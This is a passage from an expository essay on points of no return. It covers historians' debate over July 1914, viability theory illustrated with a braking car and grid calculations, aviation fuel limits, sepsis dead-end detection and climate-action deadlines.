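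The best test is Bethmann's response to Grey's warning. At about three in the morning on 30 July, he telegraphed Vienna that Germany would not let its ally drag it into a world conflagration, and urged the Austrians to negotiate. Levy attributes this to the British warning, since Bethmann had reacted much more calmly to the earlier news that Russia was about to mobilize against Austria-Hungary. Trachtenberg attributes it to the Russian measures. The political scientist Dale Copeland thinks Bethmann wanted war and was only pretending to try to prevent it. In support of Copeland's view, Bethmann had waited twelve hours before forwarding the kaiser's proposal to halt in Belgrade, and had removed its statement that war was no longer necessary. On the evening of 30 July, he also suspended a new appeal to Vienna within about two hours of sending it.

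Bethmann's fear of war with Britain was probably genuine, given the timing of his telegrams and the kaiser's eagerness to accept British neutrality on 1 August. But this fear doesn't show whether he preferred a local war or a continental one. On 8 July he said the assassination offered the chance of a victorious war, or of a crisis that might split Germany's opponents, which suggests either outcome would have suited him.

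### A later war instead

Many scholars who accept that diplomats could have ended the July crisis peacefully think another crisis would soon have led to war. The British historian F. H. Hinsley thought war would have come "at no distant date". William Thompson, another contributor to Goertz and Levy, bases a similar argument on rivalries between pairs of states whose leaders regard each other as threatening competitors. He counts 21 such rivalries in 1913 that involved at least one European country, and links 15 of them to the developments that led to war. Many of these governments were also building up their armed forces. Thompson compares the result to dry firewood, which catches fire more often than wet wood, whoever lights the match. He claims only that these conditions made war more probable, not inevitable.

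Levy gives a more specific reason to expect another war. German generals knew, as Lebow does, that their plan would soon be useless, which gave them a reason to fight before 1917. As the deadline approached, they would have pressed harder to turn any crisis into a war. If this raised the chance of war to 50 per cent in each of three yearly crises, the chance of avoiding war in all three would be 12.5 per cent.

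Lebow replies that German leaders had repeatedly rejected their generals' calls for war, and that the kaiser and Bethmann accepted the risk in 1914 only because the assassination created unusually favourable conditions. He adds that after 1917 Germany would have had to adopt a defensive plan. Franz Ferdinand, as emperor, might have been too busy with a conflict in Hungary to attack Serbia, and Russia might have had a revolution. Lebow concludes in *Forbidden Fruit* that the war itself was highly contingent, not merely its timing. But his forecast for 1917 is less secure than his account of 1914, because he assumes the generals would have given up a plan that no longer worked, although he says some of them already doubted it in 1914 and kept it anyway.

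Avoiding war in 1914 would not necessarily have meant avoiding it for good. Albertini said only that a timely British warning would have prevented the European war "at least for the time being". Suppose that on 29 July the best available action would have reduced the chance of a general war in 1914 to 20 per cent, and that another crisis would have followed in each of the next three years. With Lebow's even chance of getting through all three, the chance of a general war by the end of 1917 would have been 60 per cent. With the 12.5 per cent chance calculated from Levy's argument, it would have been 90 per cent. On the second estimate, someone who calls an outcome unavoidable at 90 per cent could say that war by the end of 1917 was already unavoidable on 29 July, even though war in 1914 could still have been avoided.

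Even that conclusion would be premature, because it assumes that nobody would have used the extra years to make war less likely. Governments might have limited their armies, changed their alliances or settled the quarrel over Serbia. A later war might also have been different. Lebow thinks a Germany on the defensive would not have invaded Belgium, and that Britain would then have stayed out.

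## The view that it can be calculated in advance

Historians disagree about when the war of 1914 became unavoidable partly because nobody knows how the kaiser or the tsar would have answered an unsent message. Engineers, by contrast, can usually write down how a car or a robot will respond to anything its operator might do, then work out which situations make a crash unavoidable. The machine passes its point of no return when it enters one of those situations. On this view, people identify points of no return only in hindsight because they lack a model of the system, and a good enough model would let them identify the point before reaching it. The falling ball was a simple case, since its mass and the strength of the net determined, before anyone let go, when it would pass the point of no return.

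The mathematics comes mainly from viability theory, which the French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin and his collaborators developed to study how to keep a changing system within set limits. Control engineers use a closely related method called reachability analysis.

### States with no way out

The calculation starts from the state of the system, x, a set of numbers that describes the system fully enough to work out what could happen next. For a car approaching an obstacle, the state is its distance and its speed, because distance alone doesn't determine whether the car can stop. The control, u, is what the operator chooses at each moment, such as how hard to brake, and U is the range of available choices. The dynamics, f, are the rule that gives the rate at which the state changes:

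x′(t) = f(x(t), u(t)), with u(t) in U.

The constraint set, K, contains every acceptable state. U is the option set, and the outcome to prevent is failure, which occurs when the system leaves K. Anyone who writes the problem in this form has to supply the net that Davis asked for.

It might seem enough to tell the operator to stay in K at every moment. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, explain why it isn't: the system may arrive at a state that has not failed yet, but from which every course of action ends in failure. The states that avoid this problem make up the viability kernel:

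Viab(K) = {x₀ in K : for some choice of u(t), x(t) stays in K for all t ≥ 0}.

A state belongs to the kernel if at least one course of action keeps the system acceptable forever. A state that is inside K, the set of acceptable states, but outside the kernel is past the point of no return. The system is still acceptable, but it will stop being so within a finite time, whatever the operator does.

The system can't get back into the kernel before it fails, either. If it could, the operator could take it there and then follow a safe course, so the state it started from would already have been in the kernel. Leaving the kernel is therefore final as long as U, f and K stay the same.

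Davis said that a timestamp could not capture the truth about an AI takeover, and in a sense viability theory supports his view. The kernel is a region of possible states, and it settles the counterfactual question for every possible state. But a system follows only one path through those states, and the moment when that path leaves the kernel has an ordinary date.

Two further sets describe where a system can go. The reachable set of a state x₀ contains every state to which the operator could bring the system from there:

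Reach(x₀) = {y : for some u(t) and some T ≥ 0, x(T) = y}.

The capture basin reverses the question. For a target C, such as "the car has stopped", it contains every state from which the operator can reach the target in a finite time:

Capt(C) = {x₀ : for some u(t) and some T ≥ 0, x(T) is in C}.

*Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions* (Kittel, Koch and colleagues, 2017) also uses a stricter version of the basin, in which the system must stay within K on the way to the target. If the system can then remain at the target forever, every state in the stricter basin belongs to the kernel, because the operator can reach the target and stay there without leaving K.

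In robotics, a state outside the kernel is called an inevitable collision state, a term Fraichard and Asama introduced in *Inevitable collision states*. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the example of a vehicle two metres from a large wall and travelling at 100 km/h. He also imagines a small aeroplane that flies into a cave with a complicated network of corridors, where it may have no way to avoid a crash. If it has none, every position inside the cave is past the point of no return, and so is any position outside from which the pilot can no longer avoid the entrance.

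### A braking car

A car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) towards a lorry that has broken down in its lane. Let d be the distance to the lorry and v the car's speed. Suppose for now that the driver can only brake, by at most 8 m/s². The dynamics are

d′ = −v and v′ = −u, with u between 0 and 8,

until the car stops. The constraint is that d must not fall below zero.

A car that brakes at a constant rate a stops after v/a seconds. Its average speed during that time is v/2, so it covers v²/(2a) metres. The kernel is therefore

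{(d, v) : d ≥ v²/(2a)}.

At 30 m/s the stopping distance is 900/16, or 56.25 metres. Suppose the driver is 120 metres from the lorry, looking at a phone and keeping a steady speed. The car leaves the kernel after about 2.1 seconds and hits the lorry after 4. For the 1.9 seconds in between, braking can no longer prevent the crash, but the car is undamaged and on the road, and a passenger would see nothing different about it.

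At 50 metres from the lorry, the driver should still brake, because the car would then hit it at √(30² − 2 × 8 × 50), or 10 m/s, instead of 30. The car has passed the point of no return for a collision, but perhaps not for a fatal one. Avoiding a fatal collision involves a different constraint set and therefore a different kernel.

Engineers often calculate a margin for each state as well as whether it is safe. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) describes the usual method. For each possible course of action, one finds the moment when the system comes closest to failure, and then chooses the course for which that closest approach is least bad. For the car, the best course is to brake at once, and the margin is

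d − v²/(2a).

The distance left minus the stopping distance is 63.75 metres when the car is 120 metres away and zero at the point of no return. At 50 metres it is −6.25 metres, because the car needs 6.25 metres more road to stop. A dashboard that displayed this number would let the driver see the point of no return approaching. The calculation requires only the distance, the speed and the car's braking rate, all of which are available before the crash.

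The result depends on what the driver can do. If the next lane is empty, the driver could swerve. If the car has to move 3 metres sideways and can accelerate sideways at 8 m/s², the swerve takes √(2 × 3/8), or about 0.87 seconds, during which the car travels 26 metres. At 50 metres, a driver who can only brake is certain to crash, but one who can steer still has 24 metres in which to begin. (The calculation ignores any slowing down, since a tyre that is gripping the road to turn has less grip left for braking.) A driver who takes a second to react travels 30 metres before the brakes come on, so that driver's last chance to stop is at 86.25 metres.

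### Two dates for the same approach

Nobody knows exactly how well a car will brake on a given stretch of road. Suppose its maximum deceleration could be anything from 6 to 9 m/s², depending on the surface. At 6 m/s² the car needs 75 metres to stop, and at 9 m/s² it needs 50. The driver can stop on any of these surfaces from 75 metres or more, and on none of them from less than 50. In between, whether the driver can stop depends on the surface.

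Viability theory handles this by adding a disturbance w, which the operator doesn't choose, to the dynamics:

x′(t) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t)), with w(t) in W.

The guaranteed viability kernel is the largest part of K within which some rule for choosing u can keep the system forever, whatever values the disturbance w takes in W. For the car at 30 m/s, this kernel ends at 75 metres. If w always takes its most favourable value, the boundary is at 50 metres.

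The same drive therefore has two dates. A car that starts 120 metres away and never slows down loses its guarantee of safety after 1.5 seconds and its last chance of stopping after 2.3. These are the two thresholds for q, the lowest probability of the outcome that any available action could achieve. It rises above zero at 75 metres and reaches one at 50. If every braking rate from 6 to 9 is equally likely, the values in between are given by

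q = 150/d − 2,

so at 60 metres a driver who brakes at once has an even chance. An engineer who certifies cars will care about the first date, and a passenger who has just noticed the lorry will care about the second. Neither date is wrong.

Finding the guaranteed kernel means planning for the worst case. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, describe the calculation as a game between the operator and an opponent who controls the disturbance and can adapt to the operator's choice at every instant. For a driver, the opponent represents whichever road surface is worst for the driver's current choice, so a plan that beats the opponent works on every surface the car might meet. If W includes very harsh disturbances, however, the guaranteed kernel may be tiny or empty, and someone who insists on a guarantee will conclude that it was too late from the start.

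*Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (Alvarez, Zaleski and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to cases where people disagree about how a system works. Its main example is a lake that receives phosphorus from nearby farms. Too much phosphorus makes the lake eutrophic, or so rich in nutrients that wildlife suffers and people stop wanting to swim there. The lake's state consists of the phosphorus inflow and the concentration already in the water. The lake loses some phosphorus through outflow and sedimentation, but the sediment also releases some, and it releases much more once the concentration is high. Because farmers can change the inflow only gradually, they can start cutting too late. The paper identifies a state in which the lake is still low in nutrients, but even the fastest cuts the farmers will accept can't keep the concentration below the limit.

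Alvarez and colleagues then imagine a mayor and a farmers' representative who accept the same measurements, the same limits and the same range of possible cuts. The two interpret past observations differently, so they use different figures for how quickly the lake loses phosphorus and how much the sediment returns, and they get different kernels. The paper shows that cooperation can fail even when the lake is in a state that belongs to both kernels, where both think they can save it. From one such state, the mayor's only safe course is to cut as fast as possible, and by the mayor's own calculations this will take the lake through states that the farmers' representative regards as lost.

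The guaranteed kernel avoids the problem by treating the committee members' disagreement as a disturbance. From any state in the kernel, a single policy will protect the lake whichever member is right. Once the lake leaves the kernel, no single policy has that guarantee, though one member may still be right that the lake can recover.

### Deleting the lost states

The car's kernel has a simple formula, but most systems do not. A computer can find a kernel by elimination instead. It starts with every acceptable state and deletes each one from which no action leads to a state that is still on the list. It then goes through the shortened list in the same way, and stops when a pass deletes nothing. Ocaña Anaya, De Lara and colleagues (2018), in *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models*, write this for a system that moves in steps, so that f(x, u) is the next state:

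V₀ = K

Vₖ₊₁ = {x in Vₖ : for some u, f(x, u) is in Vₖ}.

A toy car is on a track of squares, 0 to 6 squares from a wall, with a speed of 0 to 3. On each move it advances by its speed, and the driver then either keeps that speed or reduces it by one. The car crashes if it has to advance further than the distance left. There are 28 states, each a combination of distance and speed. The table shows the pass on which the computer deletes each state, with a dash for those it never deletes.

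| Speed | 0 squares left | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | – |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | – | – | – | – |
| 1 | 1 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 0 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |

The first pass deletes the six states in which the car will crash on its next move. The second deletes three states from which the car can survive one move, but only by entering one of those six. The third deletes the state with speed 3 and five squares left. The fourth deletes nothing, so the remaining 18 states are the kernel.

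The number in the table also gives the move on which the car crashes if the driver does as well as possible. From speed 3 with five squares left, the car advances to two squares from the wall and slows to 2. It then advances to the last square, slows to 1, and hits the wall on the third move. Someone who checked only the next move for a crash would not have predicted one until the car was on the last square.

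In some systems, though, the point of no return comes almost at the same time as the failure, so there is hardly any time in which people could have passed it without noticing. Ocaña Anaya and colleagues studied a model of hake and anchovy off Peru, in which managers want to keep both stocks above a minimum and allow a minimum catch of each. If both stocks can at least replace themselves at those minimum levels, one pass of the calculation is enough to find the kernel. It contains every pair of stocks that will still be above both limits next year if only the minimum catches are taken this year. Under that condition, any fishery in the model that can get through one year can continue indefinitely. Heim and Spröwitz (2018), in *Beyond Basins of Attraction*, obtained a similar result for two simple models of a running animal or robot. Except in unusual cases, a step that didn't end in a fall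 left the runner able to keep running indefinitely.

### The cost of the calculation

The list of states grows very quickly with the number of variables. If each variable can take 100 values, the list has 10,000 states for two variables, ten billion for five and 10²⁰ for ten. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* describes grid calculations as intractable in practice beyond about five variables. According to Heim and Spröwitz, faster methods can usually handle six to ten, but only for particular kinds of system. A model of July 1914 that included only the military readiness and willingness to fight of each of five governments would already have ten variables, and few historians would accept such a crude model.

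Engineers can sometimes avoid this problem. Bansal and colleagues describe how to split certain large systems into smaller ones and solve each separately. Others train neural networks to approximate the answer without going through every state, but these approximations are generally not guaranteed to be correct (Tabbara, Badr and Sibai, 2025, *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*).

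Grids also introduce errors, because a real car can be at any distance, not only those on the grid. Suppose the grid has a point every 20 metres and the computer classifies each position by the nearest point. The car at 30 m/s needs 56.25 metres to stop, but the computer will classify it as safe at 52 metres because the nearest point, 60 metres, is safe.

The best-known algorithm for continuous systems, which the mathematician Patrick Saint-Pierre published in 1994, tends to overestimate the kernel. It predicts where each action will take the system and, to allow for the gaps in the grid, counts every grid point near that position as a possible next state. A state stays on the list if any of these neighbours does. Kittel and colleagues note that the result generally includes some states outside the true kernel, though the proportion falls as the grid gets finer. Anyone who uses a coarse grid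 may therefore put the point of no return too late. Stopping the deletions early has the same effect, because the list still includes states that the remaining passes would have removed.

Tabbara and colleagues deal with this by calculating a lower and an upper bound on the margin for each cell of the grid. If the lower bound is above zero, every state in the cell is safe. If the upper bound is below zero, every state in it is lost. They can calculate the upper bound only when the operator has a finite number of actions to choose from. They divide the undecided cells into smaller ones and repeat the calculation. They tested the method on five systems, the largest with five variables.

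It is usually harder to prove that a state is lost than that it is safe, because one has to rule out every plan, including combinations of actions that nobody would think of trying, rather than find a single plan that works. The deletion method rules out every plan automatically for a toy car, but people who declare a lake or a firm beyond saving have rarely done anything comparable.

### Four points of no return on one river

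The kernel includes states that are safe without any help and states that are safe only because somebody is working hard to keep them so. Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues (2016), in *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states*, separate the two. They compare a society to a boat on a river that runs through sunny and dark country, where the sun represents acceptable conditions. The boat can drift with the current, which stands for what happens by default, or its crew can row, which stands for management. In some places the current is too strong to row against. Their classification depends on where the crew can still get to:

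| Group | Region | What the crew can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream | Shelter | Stay in the sun for ever without rowing |
| Upstream | Glade | Row to a shelter without leaving the sun |
| Upstream | Lake | Stay in the sun by continuing to row, or reach a shelter by crossing the dark |
| Upstream | The rest | Reach a shelter, but only after a time in the dark |
| Downstream | Backwater | Stay in the sun by continuing to row, but never reach a shelter |
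| Downstream | The rest | Reach a backwater, but only after a time in the dark |
| Eddies | | Return to the sun again and again, but never stay there |
| Abysses | | See the sun a limited number of times at most, then lose it for good |
| Trenches | | Never see the sun again |

Kittel and colleagues translate these terms into viability theory. The shelters are the viability kernel of the sunny region when nobody rows. With rowing, the kernel also includes the glades, lakes and backwaters. The upstream group is the capture basin of the shelters.

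The car is an easy case. If it is parked in front of the lorry, it is in a shelter. If it is moving but has room to stop, it is in a glade. If it is moving without enough room to stop, it is in an abyss while it is still undamaged and in a trench once it is wrecked.

The boat can move down the list of five groups but never up, so each of the four boundaries between them is a point of no return for a different outcome. Once the crew leaves the upstream group, it can never again be safe without effort. If it then leaves the downstream group, it can't stay safe for long even with effort. Once it enters an abyss, it can no longer avoid permanent darkness, which begins when it enters a trench.

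A crew can cross the first boundary without anything bad happening. In a lake, it has to choose between rowing forever and passing through darkness to reach a shelter. Kittel and colleagues distinguish lakes where the crew can put off this choice indefinitely from those where the current imposes a deadline. In the second kind, a crew that refuses to enter the dark will end up in a backwater. It will have stayed in the sun throughout and lost only the chance to stop rowing. Heitzig and colleagues give the example of a "machine world" in which people control nature in the smallest detail but have altered ecosystems so much that they can't go back to relying on them.

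### What belongs in the model

All these boundaries are final only for a fixed set of options, dynamics and limits. Alvarez and colleagues explain that if a lake is outside the kernel, people can still accept a higher phosphorus limit, allow stronger measures, or change how the lake itself behaves, which is usually the hardest. Letting the driver of the toy car brake harder, reducing the speed by two on each move instead of one, makes three of the ten deleted states safe again, including the one with speed 3 and five squares left. So a new invention can save a system that was correctly calculated to be past saving, and the calculation cannot predict that invention.

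The requirement that a system stay acceptable forever can also be too strict. For some limits, the lake model has no kernel, because even the minimum inflow the farmers need eventually pushes the concentration over the limit. The lake then has no point of no return, because it was never safe. As with Collins's empires, it is more useful to ask about survival over a limited period, and one can calculate this by stopping the deletion method after a fixed number of passes.

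Human decisions are harder to place in the model. In a model of July 1914, Germany's choices could be part of the control, the disturbance or the dynamics. If they are part of the control, war remains avoidable for as long as the German government could have chosen peace. If they are a disturbance and the calculation plans for the worst, Russia may never have had a guarantee of peace. If they are part of the dynamics, the modeller has to specify what Germany would have done in every situation, which is what Levy and Fischer's school disagree about. Mathematics can't determine which option is right, but the modeller has to state which one they chose. The distinction between "could not" and "would not" applies here too, because a model treats whatever is in the control as possible and takes the rest as given.

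The calculation also depends on knowing the dynamics. Car makers can test brakes on hundreds of cars and many surfaces, so they know what would happen in states that a particular driver never reaches. The mayor and the farmers' representative have only one lake, and its history fits both of their models. Waiting for more years of measurements might show which model is right, but only if the lake passes through states where their predictions differ.

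## Calculated points of no return in aviation, medicine and climate policy

Pilots are in a better position than the mayor and the farmers' representative to identify a point of no return in advance. Aircraft of the same type have made thousands of earlier flights, so a crew knows how fast the engines burn fuel and can work out before take-off when it will be too late to turn back. Doctors have thousands of patients' records, but each patient received only one course of treatment. Climate scientists have only one planet to study, though they can test much of the physics in laboratories. Researchers have also calculated points of no return in medicine and climate policy, but their results depend much more on assumptions than a flight crew's do.

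### Enough fuel to go back

Suppose a crew has fuel for 10 hours, flies out at 400 knots (nautical miles per hour) and could fly home at 500. The pilots' association AOPA derives the point of no return from the fact that the distance out equals the distance back. If E is the hours of fuel, O the outbound speed, H the homebound speed and t the time at which the crew turns round, then

Ot = H(E − t), so t = EH/(O + H).

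This gives 10 × 500/900, or about 5.6 hours, when the aircraft is about 2,220 nautical miles from home.

*Point of No Return (PNR)*, an aviation reference page, calculates E after subtracting the fuel that the crew wants to have left on arriving back over the departure airfield. James Albright, who writes for other pilots, prefers to call the resulting point the point of safe return. If the reserve is enough for another hour of flying, the crew could get back from as far as 2,440 miles by using it up. So the flight has two points of no return, much like the car braking on an unknown road surface.

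The crew knows how much fuel it has, how quickly the engines burn it and how fast the aircraft is going. It has to estimate only the speed home, which depends mainly on the wind. An aircraft that flies at 450 knots in still air would have the speeds in the example if it met a 50-knot headwind on the way out and had the same wind behind it on the way back. If the wind dropped just as the crew turned back at 2,220 miles, the return would take 4.9 hours instead of 4.4, and the extra half hour would come out of the reserve.

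An alternative airport can move the point of no return in either direction. If there is a usable airfield on the route, 600 miles from home, the crew only has to get back that far, so the point is about 2,490 miles out, after 6.2 hours. But a crew worried about fog at home may reserve an hour of fuel to divert to a nearby airfield, which reduces E to 9 and moves the point closer to home, to 2,000 miles out. For airfields off the route, pilots can use an online calculator such as *Radius of Action Returning to Alternate Base*.

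Passing the point is seldom dangerous. In Albright's example, the flight plan for a business jet going from Bedford, Massachusetts, to Geneva put the point 1,161 miles out. The jet had more than enough range to reach Geneva, so passing the point meant only that the crew could no longer return home without refuelling. American regulations don't require crews to calculate the point. Pilots distinguish it from the equal time point, which Code7700, the site Albright writes for, defines as the place where it would take as long to reach an airport ahead as one behind. On a 3,000-mile flight at the speeds above, that is about 1,670 miles out. For the next 550 miles, it is quicker to go on, but the crew can still turn back.

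The formula gives the right point only if the crew's fuel figure is right. In July 1983 an Air Canada Boeing 767 ran out of fuel midway through a domestic flight. Its fuel gauge was not working, and a calculation error led the crew to believe the tanks held more fuel than they did. Any point of no return calculated from that figure would have been wrong. The pilots glided to an old airfield that had become a racetrack, and all 69 people on board survived, so the crew had more options than a fuel calculation would suggest.

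### Dead-ends in intensive care

In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) tried to calculate when it becomes too late to save a patient with sepsis, a condition in which the body damages its own organs while responding to an infection. They call a patient's state a dead-end if the patient will die no matter what treatment follows.

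The study used the intensive-care records of 19,611 patients, of whom 1,881 died. It divided the records, which contained 44 measurements and observations, into four-hour steps. It sorted treatment into 25 combinations, each pairing one of five levels of intravenous fluid with one of five levels of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). One neural network summarized each patient's history up to a given step as a state.

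A second network estimated how likely death was from each state even with the best treatment. This is q, the lowest achievable probability of the outcome, which here is death. It is one at death and zero when the patient leaves intensive care alive. For every other state s,

q(s) = the smallest value, over all treatments a, of Σ T(s, a, s′) q(s′),

where T(s, a, s′) is the probability that treatment a takes the patient from s to s′. For example, suppose one treatment leads half the time to a dead-end and half the time to a state where q is 0.2, while another always leads to a state where q is 0.5. The first carries a 60 per cent risk of death and the second 50 per cent, so q is 0.5 now. Repeating this step works backwards from the ends of the records, and a dead-end is any state where q is one. A third network estimated the highest achievable probability of recovery, as a check.

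The networks' estimates were too rough for the researchers to look for values of exactly one, so they raised a red flag when the estimated chance of death was above 25 per cent and that of recovery was below 75 per cent. The networks tend to underestimate the risk of death, so the real danger was probably greater. But these figures were for the median of the 25 treatments, so other treatments may have looked better. A red flag is therefore a sign of danger, and Fatemi and colleagues warn against reading it as an exact dead-end.

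They tested the method on 2,942 patients whose records they had not used for training, 282 of whom died. Forty-eight hours before the end of the record, they judged that 2.7 per cent of the patients who died had already entered a dead-end, with a false-positive rate of 0.2 per cent. Because far more patients survived than died, even this low rate produces a substantial share of false alarms. If these percentages apply to the whole test group, the method flagged about 8 patients who died and 5 who recovered and so could not have been in dead-ends.

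Red flags that persisted were much more reliable. They lasted more than eight hours in 32.6 per cent of the patients who died (about 92 people) and 0.5 per cent of those who survived (about 13), so nearly nine in ten patients with such a flag died. But a doctor who waits for that evidence loses eight hours in which treatment might have worked.

The researchers also compared 74 patients who died with 77 who survived. All had at least one red or yellow flag (yellow has a looser threshold) and long enough records before and after it. The two groups looked similar at first. Their estimated prospects worsened sharply some four to eight hours before the flag, then improved for the survivors and collapsed for the others. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that the two groups were not inherently different and that better treatments had been available. That may be right, but patients who look alike on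 44 measurements can still differ in ways nobody measured, such as which bacteria they had.

### Treatments nobody tried

Showing that a patient could no longer be saved requires knowing what would have happened under every other course of treatment. With 25 choices every four hours, there are about 244 million possible courses in a single day. The study covered fewer than 20,000 patients, and their doctors favoured the treatments they thought best. If no doctor gave large amounts of fluid to patients in a particular state, nobody can learn from the records whether it would have helped. The network still produces an estimate, but it has to extrapolate from other patients or other treatments.

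Doctors also tend to give the strongest drugs to the sickest patients. Unless the measurements fully capture how ill those patients were, a drug may seem to cause deaths that would have happened anyway. Even when doctors did use a treatment, a run of failures may be weak evidence that it cannot work. If 20 similar patients received it and all died, the true survival rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, since the chance of 20 deaths in a row would then be about 5 per cent (0.86²⁰).

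The 25 combinations also leave out antibiotics, surgery and everything else an intensive-care unit can do. An operation to drain an abscess could still help a patient whom fluids and vasopressors could not.

The records also make it hard to distinguish patients who could not have survived from those who died after treatment was stopped. Fatemi and colleagues treated the last entry for a patient who died as the moment of death, although that entry might date from days earlier, when staff disconnected life support or the patient asked to stop treatment. They cite notes about moving a patient to "comfort measures only" as confirmation that dead-ends exist. Such notes show that the doctors had given up hope, no doubt often correctly, but stopping treatment also makes death more certain. A system trained on these records could learn to recognize the patients whom doctors stop treating.

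Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023) developed the method further in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their version estimates a distribution of possible results, and users can choose how cautious it should be about the worst ones. It gave warnings 10 hours earlier on average than previous methods and improved detection by 20 per cent. A more cautious alarm goes off earlier for the same patient, ideally while treatment can still work. The extra hours could therefore be very useful to doctors, but they don't show that patients became impossible to save 10 hours sooner than researchers had thought. Better statistics also can't show what treatments that no one gave would have done. Researchers would need a randomized trial to find out, and it could ethically include only treatments that doctors considered reasonable.

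### The last year to start cutting emissions

Climate scientists can simulate policies that no government has tried, because their models rest on physical laws, not only on records of past policies. But the detailed models are far too large for an ordinary viability calculation. *On determining the point of no return in climate change* (van Zalinge, Feng and colleagues, 2017) uses one with about 100,000 variables.

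They avoided the problem by considering only a few options and a single result, the average global temperature in 2100. They started from 200 simulations in which the amount of carbon dioxide (CO₂) in the air suddenly doubles. They assumed that the effects of smaller changes add up, which let them use the model's response to predict the temperature for any other path of emissions. They then supposed that governments began cutting emissions by about 4 per cent a year, and looked for the first starting year that would no longer give a 90 per cent chance of staying within 2 °C of pre-industrial temperatures. That year was 2022, 2026 or 2029, depending on how emissions had developed before the cuts began.

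When Van Zalinge and colleagues assumed instead that people could control the concentration of CO₂ directly, the point of no return came around 2050. This date is later because direct control would avoid a delay in the climate system, where the concentration keeps rising for some time after emissions start to fall. They attached little importance to the exact years because their model was highly simplified and warmed too strongly in response to CO₂.

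In *The point of no return for climate action* (2018), Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues built a simpler model from the combined results of many climate models, with random variation to represent the uncertainty. They considered three speeds of action. In the moderate case, the share of energy from sources that emit no greenhouse gases rises by two percentage points a year, and in the fast case by five. In the extreme case, all fossil-fuel emissions stop at once. The table gives the year by which action must start for a 50, 67 or 90 per cent chance of being below the limit in 2100, without large-scale removal of CO₂ from the air.

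| Speed | 2 °C, 50% | 2 °C, 67% | 2 °C, 90% | 1.5 °C, 50% | 1.5 °C, 67% | 1.5 °C, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 2040 | 2035 | 2026 | 2022 | 2018 | Already too late |
| Fast | 2050 | 2045 | 2036 | 2032 | 2027 | 2020 |
| Extreme | 2056 | 2051 | 2042 | 2038 | 2034 | 2026 |

The dates for the 2 °C limit alone span 30 years, although they all come from the same model. The speed of the cuts matters because emissions continue during the transition. From the 14 per cent share of 2015, the moderate policy takes 43 years to reach 100 per cent, and the fast one about 17. Removing CO₂ on a large scale late in the century would delay the point of no return by 6 to 10 years in most cases.

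The accepted risk matters about as much. In the moderate case, the deadline is 2026 for a 90 per cent chance of staying below 2 °C and 2035 for a 67 per cent chance. Passing the earlier date means only that the chance of exceeding 2 °C, even with this policy, has risen above one in ten. A reader who takes "point of no return" in its ordinary sense could easily give up on a target that was still likely to be met.

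Climate models cannot determine how fast governments could realistically cut emissions. Stopping all emissions overnight is physically possible, but no government would do it. Even the moderate policy was ambitious. According to Aengenheyster and colleagues, the share of renewable energy rose only from 13.55 to 14 per cent between 2005 and 2015, and the policy would have to increase it about 44 times as fast. Someone who thinks governments will never manage that should put the point of no return earlier than someone who considers only what is physically possible.

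The choice of baseline also changes the date. The Paris Agreement limits refer to warming since pre-industrial times, which Aengenheyster and colleagues measured from the late nineteenth century. Using an eighteenth-century baseline adds about 0.13 °C to the warming so far, and moves the deadline for starting the moderate policy with an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C from 2022 to 2016.

More recent assessments focus on how far warming will exceed 1.5 °C and whether it can come down again. JPI Climate's *10 Years after the Paris Agreement* (2026) reports that the lowest peak in current scenarios is around 1.7 °C, with a 50 per cent likelihood, and that none of them stabilizes warming at 1.5 °C without temporarily exceeding it. According to *The road (back) to Paris* (2025), from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), a return below 1.5 °C by 2100 is still physically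 possible. PIK's *Lacklustre new 2035 climate targets barely make a dent in temperature projections* describes a scenario with rapid action from 2025, in which emissions would have to be 26 per cent below their 2019 level by 2030 and 46 per cent below by 2035.

These findings are compatible with the 2018 calculation, which considered only the temperature in 2100 and so allowed warming to exceed the limit temporarily. It found that, with large-scale removal of CO₂, the moderate policy could start as late as 2026 and still have a 67 per cent chance of meeting the 1.5 °C limit, while the fast policy could start as late as 2036. Aengenheyster and colleagues thought these dates might be slightly too optimistic. It may be too late to avoid exceeding 1.5 °C but still possible to return to it, though returning becomes more expensive with delay. Scientists quoted by Pulse Z estimate that every five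 years without significant cuts adds about 0.1 °C and requires removing another 200 billion tonnes of CO₂, or 40 billion tonnes per year of delay, which is roughly the world's annual emissions.

Even with these calculations, people may pass the point without knowing it at the time. Aengenheyster and colleagues could run their model thousands of times and count how often it exceeded the limit, but the real climate runs only once, and natural variation makes individual years warmer or cooler than the trend. They therefore expect that scientists will probably use long averages to establish "with hindsight" that the world has crossed a threshold.

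### Four conditions

The aviation calculation works because it meets four conditions. The crew has a fixed outcome, a list of options, dynamics that others have tested, and a state that it can measure. The other two fields meet these conditions only in part:

| | Return flight | Sepsis | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed outcome | Failure to get back with fuel in reserve | Death, but the records also count the end of treatment | Warming above a chosen limit in 2100 |
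| Listed options | Turning back or diverting to a known airfield | 25 combinations of two treatments | A few speeds of emission cuts |
| Tested dynamics | Fuel use measured on many flights | Learned from treatments that doctors chose | Well-tested physics, but uncertain overall response |
| Measurable state | Fuel, position and speed | 44 measurements, with much left out | Temperature and CO₂, with natural variation |

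Researchers who know too little about the dynamics or the current state can partly make up for it by giving a probability instead of a single date, as the climate scientists did. If the outcome or the set of options is missing, they have nothing to calculate a probability of. The climate results also show that dynamics can be tested without a record of earlier disasters, since physicists can measure how CO₂ absorbs heat without one.

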